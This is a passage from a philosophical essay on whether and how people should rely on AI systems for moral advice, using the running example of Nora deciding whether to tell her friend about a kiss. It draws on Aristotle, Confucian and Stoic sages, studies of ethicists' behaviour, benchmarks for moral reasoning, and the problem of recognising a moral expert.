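On Lange's version of the total evidence view, users should still defer by default, with four exceptions. Nora should hold back if nobody has validated the system on questions of this kind, if it has shown systematic bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable adviser disagrees, or if she has a reason the system plausibly did not consider. For example, she might remember that Jess's father is seriously ill, which she never typed in. The validation requirement alone could rule out deference. Lange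 expects that few current AI systems will easily qualify as authorities, and it is much harder to validate a system on dilemmas about a friend's boyfriend than on X-rays.

Hills's objection would still apply to a system that passed all four tests. Nora would then be deferring to the chatbot, and its opinion, however good as evidence, is not part of what makes it right to tell Jess.

### Authority machines and inspiration machines

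In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) apply this debate to the design of artificial moral advisers. They imagine that Rahij notices rain while he and Sonja are deciding whether to go for a walk. He can tell her that it's raining, and then her knowledge depends on his reliability. Or he can point at the window, so that she turns round and sees for herself. Landes and colleagues want AI advisers to do the equivalent of pointing, and to be "inspiration and not authority machines".

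They hold that an adviser improves people morally only if it improves their motivation to act well, so someone who does the right thing because a machine told her to has not become a better person. They also take up Fileva's argument that people owe it to one another to use their own moral judgement, because a community works out its moral views collectively and those who merely defer free-ride on everyone else's thinking.

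Another advantage of pointing is that the source doesn't need to understand what it is pointing at. In another example, Rahij has a running joke that Sonja has botched the statistics in her paper. One day she hears it, thinks back over her draft, and realises that she has. Likewise, if a chatbot's question makes Nora think about the lease, what she learns doesn't depend on whether the chatbot has any beliefs about leases.

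Suppose Nora takes her problem to an authority machine. It asks when Jess is signing and whether Nora is sure that the man was Mark, and then instructs her to tell Jess in person this week. When she asks whether she could wait until after Jess's birthday, it says no. The exchange takes two minutes, and Nora knows what to do. But if the landlord postpones the signing by three months, she won't know whether the advice still applies, because she never learned what it was based on.

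The Socratic assistant proposed by Lara and Deckers, which Rodríguez-López and Rueda call SocrAI, would respond to Nora differently. It is meant to teach users to reason about ethics. Landes and colleagues reproduce some of the questions it would ask, such as "What makes you think that?" and "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?" Nora might begin by saying that she would rather stay out of it. When the assistant asks what that means, she says she doesn't want to influence what Jess does. The assistant asks whether Jess would still sign the lease if she knew about the kiss. Nora admits that Jess probably wouldn't, and sees that keeping quiet would influence Jess too. When the assistant asks whether anyone else could tell Jess, Nora realizes she could give Mark a few days to do it himself. She finishes without a verdict and with more to think about, but if the signing is postponed,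 she will know which of her reasons has changed.

This exchange is Socratic more because of how Nora uses it than because it is phrased as questions. Landes and colleagues note that "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can be a disguised moral instruction, while a flat assertion can make people think if they treat it as something to argue with. Users who trust the machine too much will obey it, and those who think it is guessing will ignore it. Sonja would laugh if Rahij asked whether she had run the right tests, but she would check them if a colleague trained in statistics asked. A Socratic assistant needs that colleague's credibility without becoming an authority, and it has to hold the attention of people who expect software to make their choices easier.

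By the same standard, Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor is an authority machine. Landes and colleagues suspect that its users would feel they had finished their moral work once they had entered their values.

Their objections apply most clearly to machines that give verdicts without reasons. But a chatbot could also cite the lease as its reason for telling Nora to speak, and Hills has no objection to advice that the listener critically assesses. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes testimony that people mostly defer to from cooperative testimony, and argues that the cooperative kind can be a source of moral understanding. If Nora questions the chatbot's reasons and it answers her objections, the conversation seems closer to cooperation than to deference. That could satisfy both people who want an adviser to give good reasons and people who want it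 to build understanding, as long as Nora does question it.

### Whether reliance weakens moral skill

If she never does, she may get worse at judging such things for herself. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling. As Landes and colleagues present her argument, acting well takes close attention to what matters in a particular situation, and people develop that attention through repeated practice. Someone who hands her dilemmas to a machine gets less practice. Vallor regards moral skills as valuable in themselves, and Landes and colleagues add that no improvement in someone's cooking or driving could make up for losing them. Losing another skill, such as map reading, may be no misfortune if the person learns something more useful instead. People who depend on the machine would also be in trouble if it stopped working.

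But taking advice can also be practice. Sliwa compares it to a trainee asking a more experienced doctor about a difficult X-ray, which helps with the current patient and may also make the trainee better at reading the next X-ray. Lange similarly argues that if doctors and engineers who work with AI have to watch for reasons to overrule it, they must keep using their own expertise, and so are less likely to lose it.

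Landes and colleagues cite only indirect evidence for either possibility. They refer to a 2020 study in which habitual GPS use harmed people's spatial memory, and to 2021 research on professional Go players, who improved after observing how AI programs play. Neither study measured moral judgement. The different results fit the argument about design, since drivers let the GPS choose each turn, while the Go players learned new strategies but still had to play their own games. Testing directly for moral deskilling would require something like comparing how well people judge unfamiliar cases unaided before and after months of relying on an adviser. Without such evidence, it is a plausible guess that relying on an adviser would weaken moral judgement as GPS use weakened spatial memory.

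### Choosing which questions to ask

An adviser that only asks questions still makes some of the moral judgement itself, because it has to choose which facts of Nora's situation to ask about. The assistant asked whether Jess would still sign the lease if she knew. It could have asked how Nora would feel if she broke up a couple who might have worked things out, or why she wants to report on a man she has never liked. All of these are fair questions, but the first leads towards telling Jess and the other two lead towards silence. An assistant without moral competence could choose its questions badly, and that may be harder to spot than a bad verdict, because Nora will think she reached the conclusion herself.

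Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, 2024) find a similar problem in the Socratic assistant's general standards. They suspect that its emphasis on logical argument favours theories on which moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false, and leaves too little room for emotion. If Nora said that she couldn't bear to watch Jess sign, the assistant might ask her for a proper reason, even though the feeling was the most informative thing she had told it.

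Their own proposal, iSAGE, is a language model trained on a user's writings and past decisions, which would infer her values as they change and help her reflect on them. They acknowledge that it may not be technically feasible. If it were, it could base its questions on what has mattered to Nora before, but it would still need a way to decide which of her past choices bear on this one. For example, she may once have kept quiet about a colleague's drinking, and whether that should count as a precedent depends on whether she did so out of tact or cowardice.

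## The view that an adviser needs character and practical wisdom

Nora needs more than a list of her reasons at the time to work out whether she kept quiet about her colleague from tact or cowardice. People usually expect that sort of insight from someone wise, and philosophers in several traditions have thought that nobody can be wise without being good. If they are right, Nora should take her question to a moral sage, or to whatever comes closest to one.

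### Aristotle's person of practical wisdom

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, defines practical wisdom as "a true and reasoned state of capacity to act" concerning what is good or bad for human beings. His example is the statesman Pericles, who could see what was good for himself and for people in general. He contrasts Pericles with the philosophers Anaxagoras and Thales, who knew remarkable and difficult things but not what was to their own advantage.

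Practical wisdom has to deal with particulars, because every action is taken in a particular situation. Someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, will do less for people's health than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. Nora's belief that friends should be honest with each other is general in the same way as the belief about light meat. She also has to recognise what would be honest towards Jess this week and what would just be meddling.

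This is why, in Aristotle's view, young people can become good at geometry but not practically wise. Geometry deals with abstractions, which a clever teenager can grasp, but practical wisdom requires familiarity with particulars, which comes only from experience and so takes time. In subjects whose principles come from experience, he says, the young have no real conviction and "merely use the proper language". He recommends listening to what experienced people say even when they can't prove it, because experience "has given them an eye". Hills would see relying on their word as a second-best way to form a moral belief.

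Experience is not enough, however, because a bad character can spoil practical judgement. Pleasure and pain affect people's beliefs about what to do, though not their beliefs about the angles of a triangle. Reasoning about action starts from an end, and Aristotle thinks that vice deceives people about which ends are worth pursuing. He calls the ability to achieve whatever end one has set "cleverness". A clever bad man can reason correctly from his end and bring a great evil on himself. Aristotle concludes that "it is impossible to be practically wise without being good".

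He also points out that a craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is better at his craft than one who makes it by accident, but that in matters of practical wisdom the deliberate mistake is worse. So an adviser who sees that Nora should speak but tells her what she wants to hear lacks practical wisdom, however good the adviser's private analysis is.

Aristotle considers whether people could do without practical wisdom by obeying someone who has it, as they obey doctors without studying medicine. He replies that practical wisdom is valuable in itself, and that good people choose good acts for their own sake. Following a sage's instructions would therefore not make Nora good.

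### Confucian and Stoic sages

Early Confucian writers describe two admirable figures, the *junzi* or exemplary person and the *shengren* or sage. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that the exemplary person is not a vessel. Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, takes this to mean that such a person cannot be a mere tool for delivering the appearance of virtue. In the next passage of the *Analects*, Confucius says that the exemplary person acts first and then speaks accordingly. People develop Confucian virtues such as *ren*, or humaneness, by living out roles and relationships, such as those of a daughter or a friend. Seok observes that chatbots respond to everyone generically and anonymously, but he thinks developers could train a system to recognise the duties of a role, including that of adviser.

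Confucian sages can make mistakes. Ing's *The Shortcomings of the Sages* discusses several examples from the *Mengzi*, a classic named after the Confucian philosopher Mengzi, or Mencius. The Duke of Zhou appointed his brother to oversee a conquered people, not knowing that the brother would rebel. Mengzi counts this as an error but still calls the duke a sage. He also calls three other men sages, one known for purity, one for responsibility and one for harmony, though they seem to lack Confucius's knowledge of when each quality is called for.

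Replying to Ing, the philosopher Stephen Angle argued that a sage could have perfect virtue without complete knowledge. The sage would weigh everything they knew flawlessly but might still choose badly because they could not have known a relevant fact. An adviser who told Nora to speak, and could not have known that Jess and Mark had agreed to see other people, would be wrong but not at fault. Angle also quoted a letter in which the later Confucian Wang Yangming wrote that if the ancient kings Yao and Shun had really thought themselves faultless, they would not have been sages.

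The Stoics set a higher standard. *Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents* (Murray, 2017) explains that their sage has perfect wisdom, justice, courage and temperance, and that they recognised nobody achieves this. They looked to Socrates and the Roman senator Cato the Younger for guidance. They also held that only virtue is good, and that people can control their responses to events even when they can't control the events. A Stoic sage in Nora's position would want to treat Jess well but would not fear her blame.

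All three traditions describe someone who sees what a particular situation requires, wants the right things, and acts in line with what they say. Fear and temptation don't easily distort this person's judgement.

### Whether noticing depends on caring

The best argument that an adviser needs these qualities comes from Aristotle's point about ends. Nora's story contains many facts, such as the colour of Mark's coat, the name of the bar and the date of the lease. An adviser can't work out from logic alone which of them matter. Someone who cares about Jess will think of the lease without prompting, because Jess will be stuck with it. Someone who mainly wants Nora's approval will pay more attention to her tone. Both might reason without error, but the second would start from the wrong facts, and Nora might not notice because she had overlooked the lease herself.

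If this is right, even someone who wants only good judgement backed by good reasons needs an adviser with good character. Sliwa's idea of a perspective, which combines noticing with feeling, makes it plausible that noticing and caring go together.

But people often notice a great deal about others without caring about them. A con artist can spot loneliness faster than most friends can, and an adviser who wanted only to keep her clients might study their problems carefully. A defender of Aristotle could reply that the con artist looks only for what he can use, so he would see that Jess is trusting but not that her trust gives anyone a reason to be honest with her. The adviser would notice the right things only while doing so helped her keep clients.

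This reply shows that an adviser must reliably notice what matters, and people usually do so because they care. It doesn't show that caring is the only way to do it. A program might learn to do it from many descriptions of what caring people noticed, though whether moral knowledge itself requires feeling and experience is a further dispute. Care can also mislead. In Sliwa's example, Susan was too fond of her friends to see that they might be bullying someone. Aristotle would say that Susan's affection was not properly ordered, so the adviser needs to care about the right things in the right measure.

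Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom, which issues commands about what to do, from what he calls understanding, which only judges soundly what someone else says about such matters. An adviser might need only understanding, since Nora's adviser is listening to her account and assessing it. But Aristotle adds that people credit the same individuals with both qualities, since both are concerned with particulars.

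### Standing behind one's words

Robert Sparrow thinks that who gives moral advice matters as well as what they say. *Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) describes an imaginary case in which Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps easily that night.

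Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who follows an engineer's advice about his car. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow for this, but Adam seems shallow. If the advice turns out to be wrong, Brian and Charles can tell themselves they acted sensibly, but Adam's remorse would be about his own decision, no matter who had advised him.

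Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow concludes that a moral problem belongs to a particular person in a way that a calculation does not. He also argues that some people have moral authority and others lack it, even when they say the same sentence. A sentiment can be profound from a moral exemplar but banal on a tea towel, because the exemplar's life shows an understanding of what is at stake and others can see and hear the exemplar's seriousness. Machines have no such lives, and no faces or bodies to express such seriousness, so Sparrow thinks they can advise people only in the way a book can.

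Adam would be just as shallow, though, if he had phoned a wise aunt and obeyed her without thinking it over. His example is better evidence against obeying advisers than against using machines as advisers. He would seem much less foolish if he had used the app to find out what he was overlooking and then struggled with the decision himself.

Sparrow also denies that anyone can calculate how reliable a source of moral advice is, as they might for an engineer. If so, it is a mistake to ask whether an AI system could be a reliable ethical adviser. Yet he accepts that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and that approving of a decision doesn't make it correct. An adviser could then be right more or less often, even if that were hard to measure. Sparrow would reply that shallowness is itself a way of getting a moral question wrong, not just a cause of mistakes. That seems true of Adam,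 but it doesn't count against an adviser that helps him think more deeply.

Sparrow's argument is more persuasive about advice that draws on the adviser's own experience. He accepts that theoretical advice, such as an explanation of expected utility, has the same value whoever gives it. The remark about the lease is similar, because Nora can see for herself why it matters. But suppose a friend says that she once kept a secret like this, and that the other woman never forgave her for knowing. Nora can't check this by thinking about it, and its value depends on whether it happened and whether the friend is describing it honestly. A chatbot that made the same claim about itself would be making it up. It could truthfully report that many people have described such regrets, but Nora couldn't ask any of them how similar their situation was to hers.

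A friend is also answerable for her advice. Sparrow and colleagues argue in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) that making a claim is an action others can hold the speaker responsible for, and that only someone who is responsible in this way can give testimony. If the friend's advice goes badly, she will have to face Nora, and perhaps Jess too. This gives her a reason to be careful, which matters most when Nora can't assess the advice herself.

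Sparrow also claims that people cannot tell a wise machine from a foolish one, so neither word applies to machines. But tests like the ones Haas and her co-authors propose could help people tell them apart, perhaps better than a serious expression, which a fraud can imitate. Sparrow could still say that a machine that passed would give good advice without being wise.

### How ethics professors behave

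Sparrow remarks that there is little evidence people who teach ethics are more moral than anyone else. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have spent years testing this, and *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust 2014) reviews 18 measures that compare ethicists with other philosophers, and sometimes with professors in other fields. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent professors emails that seemed to come from students. Ethicists replied to 62 per cent of them, other philosophers to 59 per cent and professors in other departments to 58 per cent. They also checked voting records, counted the cups that audiences left behind at conferences and listened for slammed doors.

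Schwitzgebel and Rust found no statistically significant difference on 15 of the 18 measures. Two measures of charitable giving produced mixed results. The remaining measure was unfavourable to ethicists. Among books on loan from leading academic libraries, 8.5 per cent of ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of other philosophy books, although the borrowers were not necessarily ethicists. When they combined 17 of the measures with equal weight, ethicists fell short of the assumed norm 30.1 per cent of the time and other philosophers 31.0 per cent.

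Ethicists did have stricter views. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. The answers about meat show how far views and conduct can diverge:

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
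| Ate such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Reported eating it at no meals in a week | 27% | 20% | 14% |

Ethicists were the most likely to say they never ate such meat, but they were no less likely than other philosophers to have eaten it the night before. Across all the issues, the correlation between professors' moral views and their behaviour was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for professors outside philosophy, differences too small to be significant. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and 1 would mean a perfect match. Schwitzgebel calls this "cheeseburger ethics", after an imaginary professor who argues for vegetarianism and then goes to the cafeteria for a burger.

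Schwitzgebel and Rust warn that they chose measures that were easy to count. They don't know, for example, whether ethicists speak more gently to their children. At the time nobody else had done such studies. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner later repeated the survey with German-speaking professors and found much the same, except that ethicists were more likely to be vegetarian.

These results suggest that skill in moral analysis does not by itself produce better conduct, but they don't show whether better conduct produces better advice. To find out, researchers would have to compare the advice of ethicists who behave well with that of ethicists who behave badly.

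### Whether a hypocrite can advise well

According to Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019), Schönegger and Wagner begin with the German philosopher Max Scheler's remark that "signposts do not walk in the direction they point to". An adviser who doesn't follow their own advice can still be right if the advice comes from someone who understands the subject.

Suppose Nora's aunt tells her to speak to Jess, and Nora knows that the aunt once kept a similar secret from a friend. The aunt may have been a coward and regretted it since, which could make her advice better. She may not believe what she is saying and just enjoy drama. Or she may not know how hard the conversation would be, because she has never had one like it. Her past conduct gives Nora a reason to ask which of these is true, but it doesn't make the advice wrong. It matters more if the aunt offers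 only a verdict than if she gives reasons Nora can examine.

Some philosophers ask for more. Michael Cholbi, for example, thinks moral experts must be moved by their own advice, partly because this would help others identify them. Researchers can also test whether a language model acts on the values it states.

But no adviser can be excused for behaving badly while giving the advice. An adviser who lies to Nora, flatters her or uses her problem to get back at Mark lacks what Lazar calls practical competence, however much the adviser knows.

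### The sage's example and the sage's advice

The philosopher Michael Smith compared two models of what people have reason to do, which help to separate advising from setting an example. Both involve imagining a fully rational version of the person. On the example model, people have reason to do whatever their rational self would do. On the advice model, which Smith prefers, they have reason to do what their rational self would advise their actual self to do.

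The same distinction applies to a sage. A sage in Nora's place would probably visit Jess, tell her calmly what happened in the bar and stay as long as Jess wanted company. But if Nora loses her temper easily and can't stop listing Mark's faults once she starts, copying the sage could turn the visit into an argument about whether she had ever given him a chance. A sage who knew this about her might tell her to send Jess a short message saying what she saw and offering to come round whenever Jess liked. That might be the right thing for Nora to do, even though a sage would never need to do it.

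This is a problem for the simplest way of using a sage as a standard. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, quotes Rosalind Hursthouse's principle that an action is right if and only if a virtuous agent would characteristically do it in the circumstances. Nora's temper is one of her circumstances, and a fully virtuous agent would not have it, so such an agent would never be in her circumstances. Stenseke also notes that people disagree about who counts as a moral exemplar.

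Asking for the sage's advice avoids some of this difficulty, but Nora has no sage to ask. *Good advice and rational action* (2000) raises the objection to Smith that people cannot know what their fully rational selves would advise, and can take advice only from other people. If Nora imagines what a wiser Nora would tell her, she is still relying on her own judgement. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, defends a version of the advice model but argues that it is too closely tied to the actual person's psychology to explain reasons unconnected with their motivation. A more rational version of Nora's brother might still have mistaken values and see nothing wrong in keeping Mark's secret.

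A real adviser therefore has to know what Nora is like, especially where she is likely to go wrong. A flawed friend who has known her for years may do this better than a wise stranger. A chatbot might do it well if she tells it about her temper, but she may leave that out or not realise it is relevant.

### Whether perfect virtue is the right standard

Even if Nora could find a morally perfect adviser, she might not want one. *Moral Saints* (Wolf, 1982) defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. Wolf says she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are saints, and argues that moral perfection is not an especially rational or good ideal of personal well-being to pursue. One of her reasons, which *Wolf on Moral Saints* (Sider) summarises as "crowding out", is that moral virtues developed to such an extreme tend to leave little room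 for other good qualities. A saint who spent every spare hour helping strangers would have little time to become a musician or keep up a hobby.

Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replies that real saints were nothing like the ones Wolf describes. The people who first come to mind, such as St Francis, fascinated almost everyone who met them and were rarely dull. He adds that there are joys only saints can know. Adams and Wolf partly have different people in mind, since a historical saint need not have met Wolf's standard of making every action as morally good as possible.

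Wolf's argument suggests that a saint might give poor advice when a problem involves more than morality, though it is about what sort of person to be and does not show that saints would give bad moral advice. If Nora were deciding whether to move abroad for a job she loved or stay near Jess, a saint who had never much wanted anything for herself might underestimate how much the job meant to Nora. Aristotle's person of practical wisdom is less likely to make that mistake, because practical wisdom concerns the good life as a whole. The Confucian sages also offer a more useful standard for an adviser than perfection, since they can be wrong and are expected to correct their errors.

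### What an adviser needs and what only an exemplar needs

Some of the sage's qualities combine different traits, which have to be separated before they can be assigned. Steadiness, for example, could mean staying calm in one's own crises or keeping to sound advice even when it annoys Nora.

| Condition | Who needs it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what matters in the particular case | Any adviser | Good reasoning from the wrong facts gives bad advice |
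| Honesty and steadiness while advising | Any adviser | Nora may not be able to tell when an adviser gives in to her |
| Attention to the advisee's weaknesses | Any adviser | The sage's own act may be wrong for Nora |
| Readiness to admit and correct mistakes | Any adviser | Even sages lack some of the facts |
| Good conduct in the rest of life | Only an exemplar | People imitate an exemplar's conduct, but they can examine an adviser's reasons |
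| Courage and self-control in one's own affairs | Only an exemplar | Nora is the one who has to speak to Jess |
| Caring about the right things | In dispute | It may be the only dependable way to notice them |
| A life that gives weight to one's words | In dispute | Nora needs it for advice she cannot check, but perhaps not for the rest |

The dispute about caring is the more serious one for AI advisers. If a system with no concern for anyone could reliably identify what mattered in unfamiliar cases, Aristotle's claim that good judgement requires goodness would not hold for advisers in general, even if it holds for people. If such systems kept missing things that a decent friend would see at once, his view would look much stronger.

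## How moral advice can be checked

To find out whether an AI system misses things that a decent friend would see, researchers have to mark its answers. A weather forecast for Saturday can be checked by Sunday, but nothing that happens after Nora speaks to Jess will show as clearly whether she was right to speak. Researchers therefore have to choose a standard of correctness, and people disagree about what it should be. Nora also has to decide whose advice to trust while she is unsure of the answer herself.

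### Four standards of correctness

An answer that passes one of these standards can fail another.

| Standard | What counts as an error | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The true moral theory | A verdict or reason that conflicts with the theory | Nobody can mark answers without first settling which theory is true |
| Majority opinion | A verdict that most people reject | Most people may share a mistake |
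| Expert-written criteria | Leaving out or mishandling something on the experts' list | The experts may share a mistake or overlook a good point |
| Reasonableness | Bad reasoning, or a verdict outside the range that reasonable people accept | Some views inside the range are unpleasant |

Cholbi (2018) argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that a moral expert must know the correct moral theory, or the best one. If utilitarianism is true, for example, an expert must accept it and give utilitarian reasons, which concern how acts affect people's well-being. Two advisers might both tell Nora to speak, one because it would spare Jess unhappiness and the other because Jess has a right not to be deceived. If utilitarianism is true, the second adviser reaches the right verdict but gives the wrong explanation.

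Dien Ho pointed out that physicists count as experts even though two of their best theories, quantum mechanics and general relativity, are incompatible. Cholbi replies that rival scientific theories can agree about what people will observe, whereas in ethics people often want an expert to settle the very judgements that a theory would have to match. He also thinks that a moral theory has to explain why an act is right, while a scientific theory may be acceptable even if all it does is predict correctly.

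Ho also observed that people settle many moral disputes without mentioning a theory. Cholbi agrees, but says that people look for an expert when ordinary discussion has failed. That seems true of some unfamiliar problems, such as a new medical technology. It is less convincing for Nora, who was stuck until someone mentioned the lease, and who needed no theory to see why it mattered. Cholbi doesn't claim to know which theory is correct, so researchers can't use his standard to mark an adviser's answers, but it does explain how an adviser could score well on every practical test and still be wrong.

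Majority opinion is much easier to measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a model that Jiang and colleagues trained on 1.75 million human moral judgements, most of them from educated crowd workers in the United States. Researchers who tested a model against judgements like these would mark it wrong whenever it sided with a minority, even if the minority was right, as early opponents of slavery were.

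Agreeing with the majority can also misrepresent what people think. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of people would advise Nora to speak. A chatbot that always gave that advice would match the majority every time, but its advice would hide how divided people are. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, larger models do something similar with dilemmas about self-driving cars, where they share people's overall preferences but express them more strongly and with almost no variation.

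Experts can assess the reasoning behind moral advice as well as the verdict. The test MoReBench has more than 23,000 expert-written criteria for 1,000 cases, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by Lazar's research group, MINT. Experts can also list the general abilities of a reliable moral judge instead of writing criteria for each case. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, by Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, discusses Owen Schaefer and Julian Savulescu's list: reasoning logically, understanding moral concepts, knowing the relevant facts, being open to changing one's mind, understanding other people's situations and avoiding bias.

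The list's main attraction is that people with different moral theories could accept it. But as Bina and colleagues point out, without a claim about moral truth, we can't say that experts are better because they know more of it. Nora's brother, who thinks a man's affairs are his own business, might reason logically and have all his facts right. He seems likely to fail only the requirement to understand other people's situations, and he might insist that he understands Jess perfectly well.

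It is also unclear who the experts are. Bina and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 philosophers, most of whom believed in moral expertise but disagreed about what a moral expert is. Almost half thought that philosophers have both better analytical skills and better knowledge of what is right in particular cases, while almost 40 per cent credited them only with better analytical skills. The respondents were judging their own profession, so the survey is weak evidence that others should let philosophers write the criteria.

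### Reasonable advice and unpleasant views

Lazar and his colleagues start from the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that citizens of a liberal democracy can reasonably disagree about deep moral questions, and they don't assume that every dilemma has an objectively right answer. Advice passes their test if it is well reasoned and its conclusion falls within a socially acceptable range. "Tell Jess this week" and "give Mark until Friday to tell her himself" could both pass. "Tell Jess, because Mark looks untrustworthy" would fail because of its reasoning, even if telling her is right.

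Lazar raises an objection to his own standard. Some views are what philosophers call suberogatory, meaning permissible to hold but unpleasant. His example is a libertarian whose whole morality rests on selfish non-interference. Such a person might tell Nora that Jess's lease is not her problem, and argue for it consistently. Lazar thinks societies can live with people like this, but he asks whether anyone should build an AI system that thinks the same way and is far more capable than people.

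Lazar sees two alternatives for such powerful systems. Developers could align them with one demanding conception of moral truth, producing what he calls a "loving machine god". That would rule out the selfish libertarian, but it should terrify everyone who doesn't share the conception. Or developers could treat these systems as liberals treat the state, limiting their power and expecting them to justify their actions in terms that the people subject to them cannot reasonably reject. Philosophers call this kind of justification public reason. Lazar prefers the second approach.

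A system built on a single moral truth could tell Nora's brother that he is wrong using a theory he has never accepted. One guided by public reason would look for reasons he could accept, such as that he would want to know if his own girlfriend were cheating. He might not be persuaded, but he could see that the advice didn't depend on beliefs he doesn't share.

Although a chatbot has none of the state's power to force Nora to do anything, one that advises millions of people could change what a society thinks, so Lazar's comparison partly applies to ordinary advisers too. His standard also requires someone to set the acceptable range, and a century ago many respectable people would have placed the brother's view well within it. For everyday advice, his standard still seems the most practical of the four, since people who disagree about Nora's decision can often agree that a reply is badly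 argued. A high score would show that a model's answers are defensible, but not that they are right.

### Answers in different languages

Social acceptability also varies between societies, and people consult the same chatbot in many languages. Some early differences between languages were due to incompetence. In a 2024 study that MINT cites, ChatGPT did no better than chance on a test of moral reasoning in Hindi. Other differences reflect whose values the models have learned. Earlier research covering more than a hundred countries found that models consistently expressed values resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European societies.

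*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) summarises that research and tests one possible cause of the differences. People may judge tax evasion less harshly where officials routinely steal public money, and text in their language might carry traces of that judgement into a model's training data. Powdthavee asked six leading models, in nine languages from Danish to Bengali, to rate how acceptable various acts were from 1 to 5.

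The first study collected 48,128 ratings. When its questions named the institution openly, for example by asking about an informal payment to an official for a permit, the ratings varied no more across languages than they did for private dilemmas about deception or loyalty. In a second study, some stories left the institutional problem implicit, and their ratings did vary more than those of private dilemmas. But the difference between the implicit and explicit stories, which Powdthavee had chosen in advance as the main comparison, was not statistically significant. The differences across languages were also modest, with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.34 points for the implicit stories.

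Nora's question is a private dilemma, so on this evidence the language she writes in may not matter much, though the language the model reasons in may matter more. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the two separately for 13 models in English and Chinese. The language of the reasoning accounted for roughly twice as much of the variation in moral judgements as the language of the question. A test that simply translates English dilemmas may also miss differences because, according to *MET* (2026), direct translation fails to adapt culture-specific items.

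Whether such variation is an error depends partly on what causes it. If tax evasion is less wrong where officials steal the money, two users in different countries could receive different answers and both be well advised. But a Hindi speaker may live in Copenhagen, so an adviser with moral competence would take account of where the user lives, which is morally relevant, and would not guess it from the language of the question. If two people's circumstances are the same and one true moral theory covers both, opposite verdicts cannot both be correct, though someone who judged each answer by local majority opinion might accept both.

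### Why non-experts may be unable to recognise an expert

Even if researchers agreed on a standard, Nora would still have to recognise an adviser who met it. In 2007, Cholbi argued that people in her position can't, and called this the credentials problem. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, sets out his argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. A moral expert gives correct moral advice very reliably, though perhaps not every time.
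2. To recognise an expert, a person has to judge whether the advice is correct or the reasons for it are good.
3. Judging this takes moral expertise, because morality has no simple test that outsiders can apply.
4. Non-experts lack this expertise.
5. Experts have it, but they don't need anyone else's advice.
6. So nobody who needs a moral expert can recognise one.

Other fields have such tests. Drivers who know nothing about engines can tell that a mechanic is competent when the car starts again. Some fields without a simple test of their own are linked to a field that has one. Most people can't assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work. Nguyen thinks morality probably lacks even this kind of link, since no other field seems to depend on its results.

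Cholbi also requires experts to be moved by their own advice, which could help Nora rule out an obvious hypocrite. But fanatics live by their principles too, and Cholbi concluded that non-experts still couldn't use his account to identify the real experts.

Nguyen mainly objects that Cholbi divides people too sharply into experts and non-experts, because almost everyone has some moral ability and even experts need help. In one of Nguyen's examples, Samantha reaches the same moral conclusions as her friend, but in moments instead of a month. When the friend has to decide at once whether to report a student for plagiarism, he has good reason to rely on her. In another example, a man who knows he is poor at judging racial insensitivity asks Jed about a Halloween costume. The man trusts Jed on this because Jed judges well on other questions that the man can assess himself.

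Nora could test a chatbot in the same way, by asking about cases where she is sure of the answer. She would be assuming that skill with those cases carries over to harder ones. That assumption is often plausible for a person like Jed, but researchers would have to check it separately for a model.

### How good the checker has to be

An example with invented figures shows how much the checker's own judgement matters. Suppose every question has a correct yes-or-no answer, and one adviser is right 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent. Everyone, including the checker, makes mistakes independently. She has no answer key, so she can only count how often each adviser agrees with her.

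If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she and the better adviser are both right in 49.5 per cent of cases (0.55 × 0.90) and both wrong in 4.5 per cent (0.45 × 0.10), so they agree in 54 per cent. She agrees with the weaker adviser in 51 per cent. The last column below shows how many cases she would need from each adviser for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

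| How often the checker is right | Agreement with the 90% adviser | Agreement with the 60% adviser | Cases needed from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| 55% | 54% | 51% | About 4,300 |
| 70% | 66% | 54% | About 260 |
| 90% | 82% | 58% | About 50 |

These figures support Cholbi's premise that recognising an expert takes moral judgement of one's own. Someone whose moral judgement is no better than a coin toss can never tell the two advisers apart, and someone whose judgement is only slightly better would need more cases than come up in any friendship. But the ability to recognise an expert comes in degrees.

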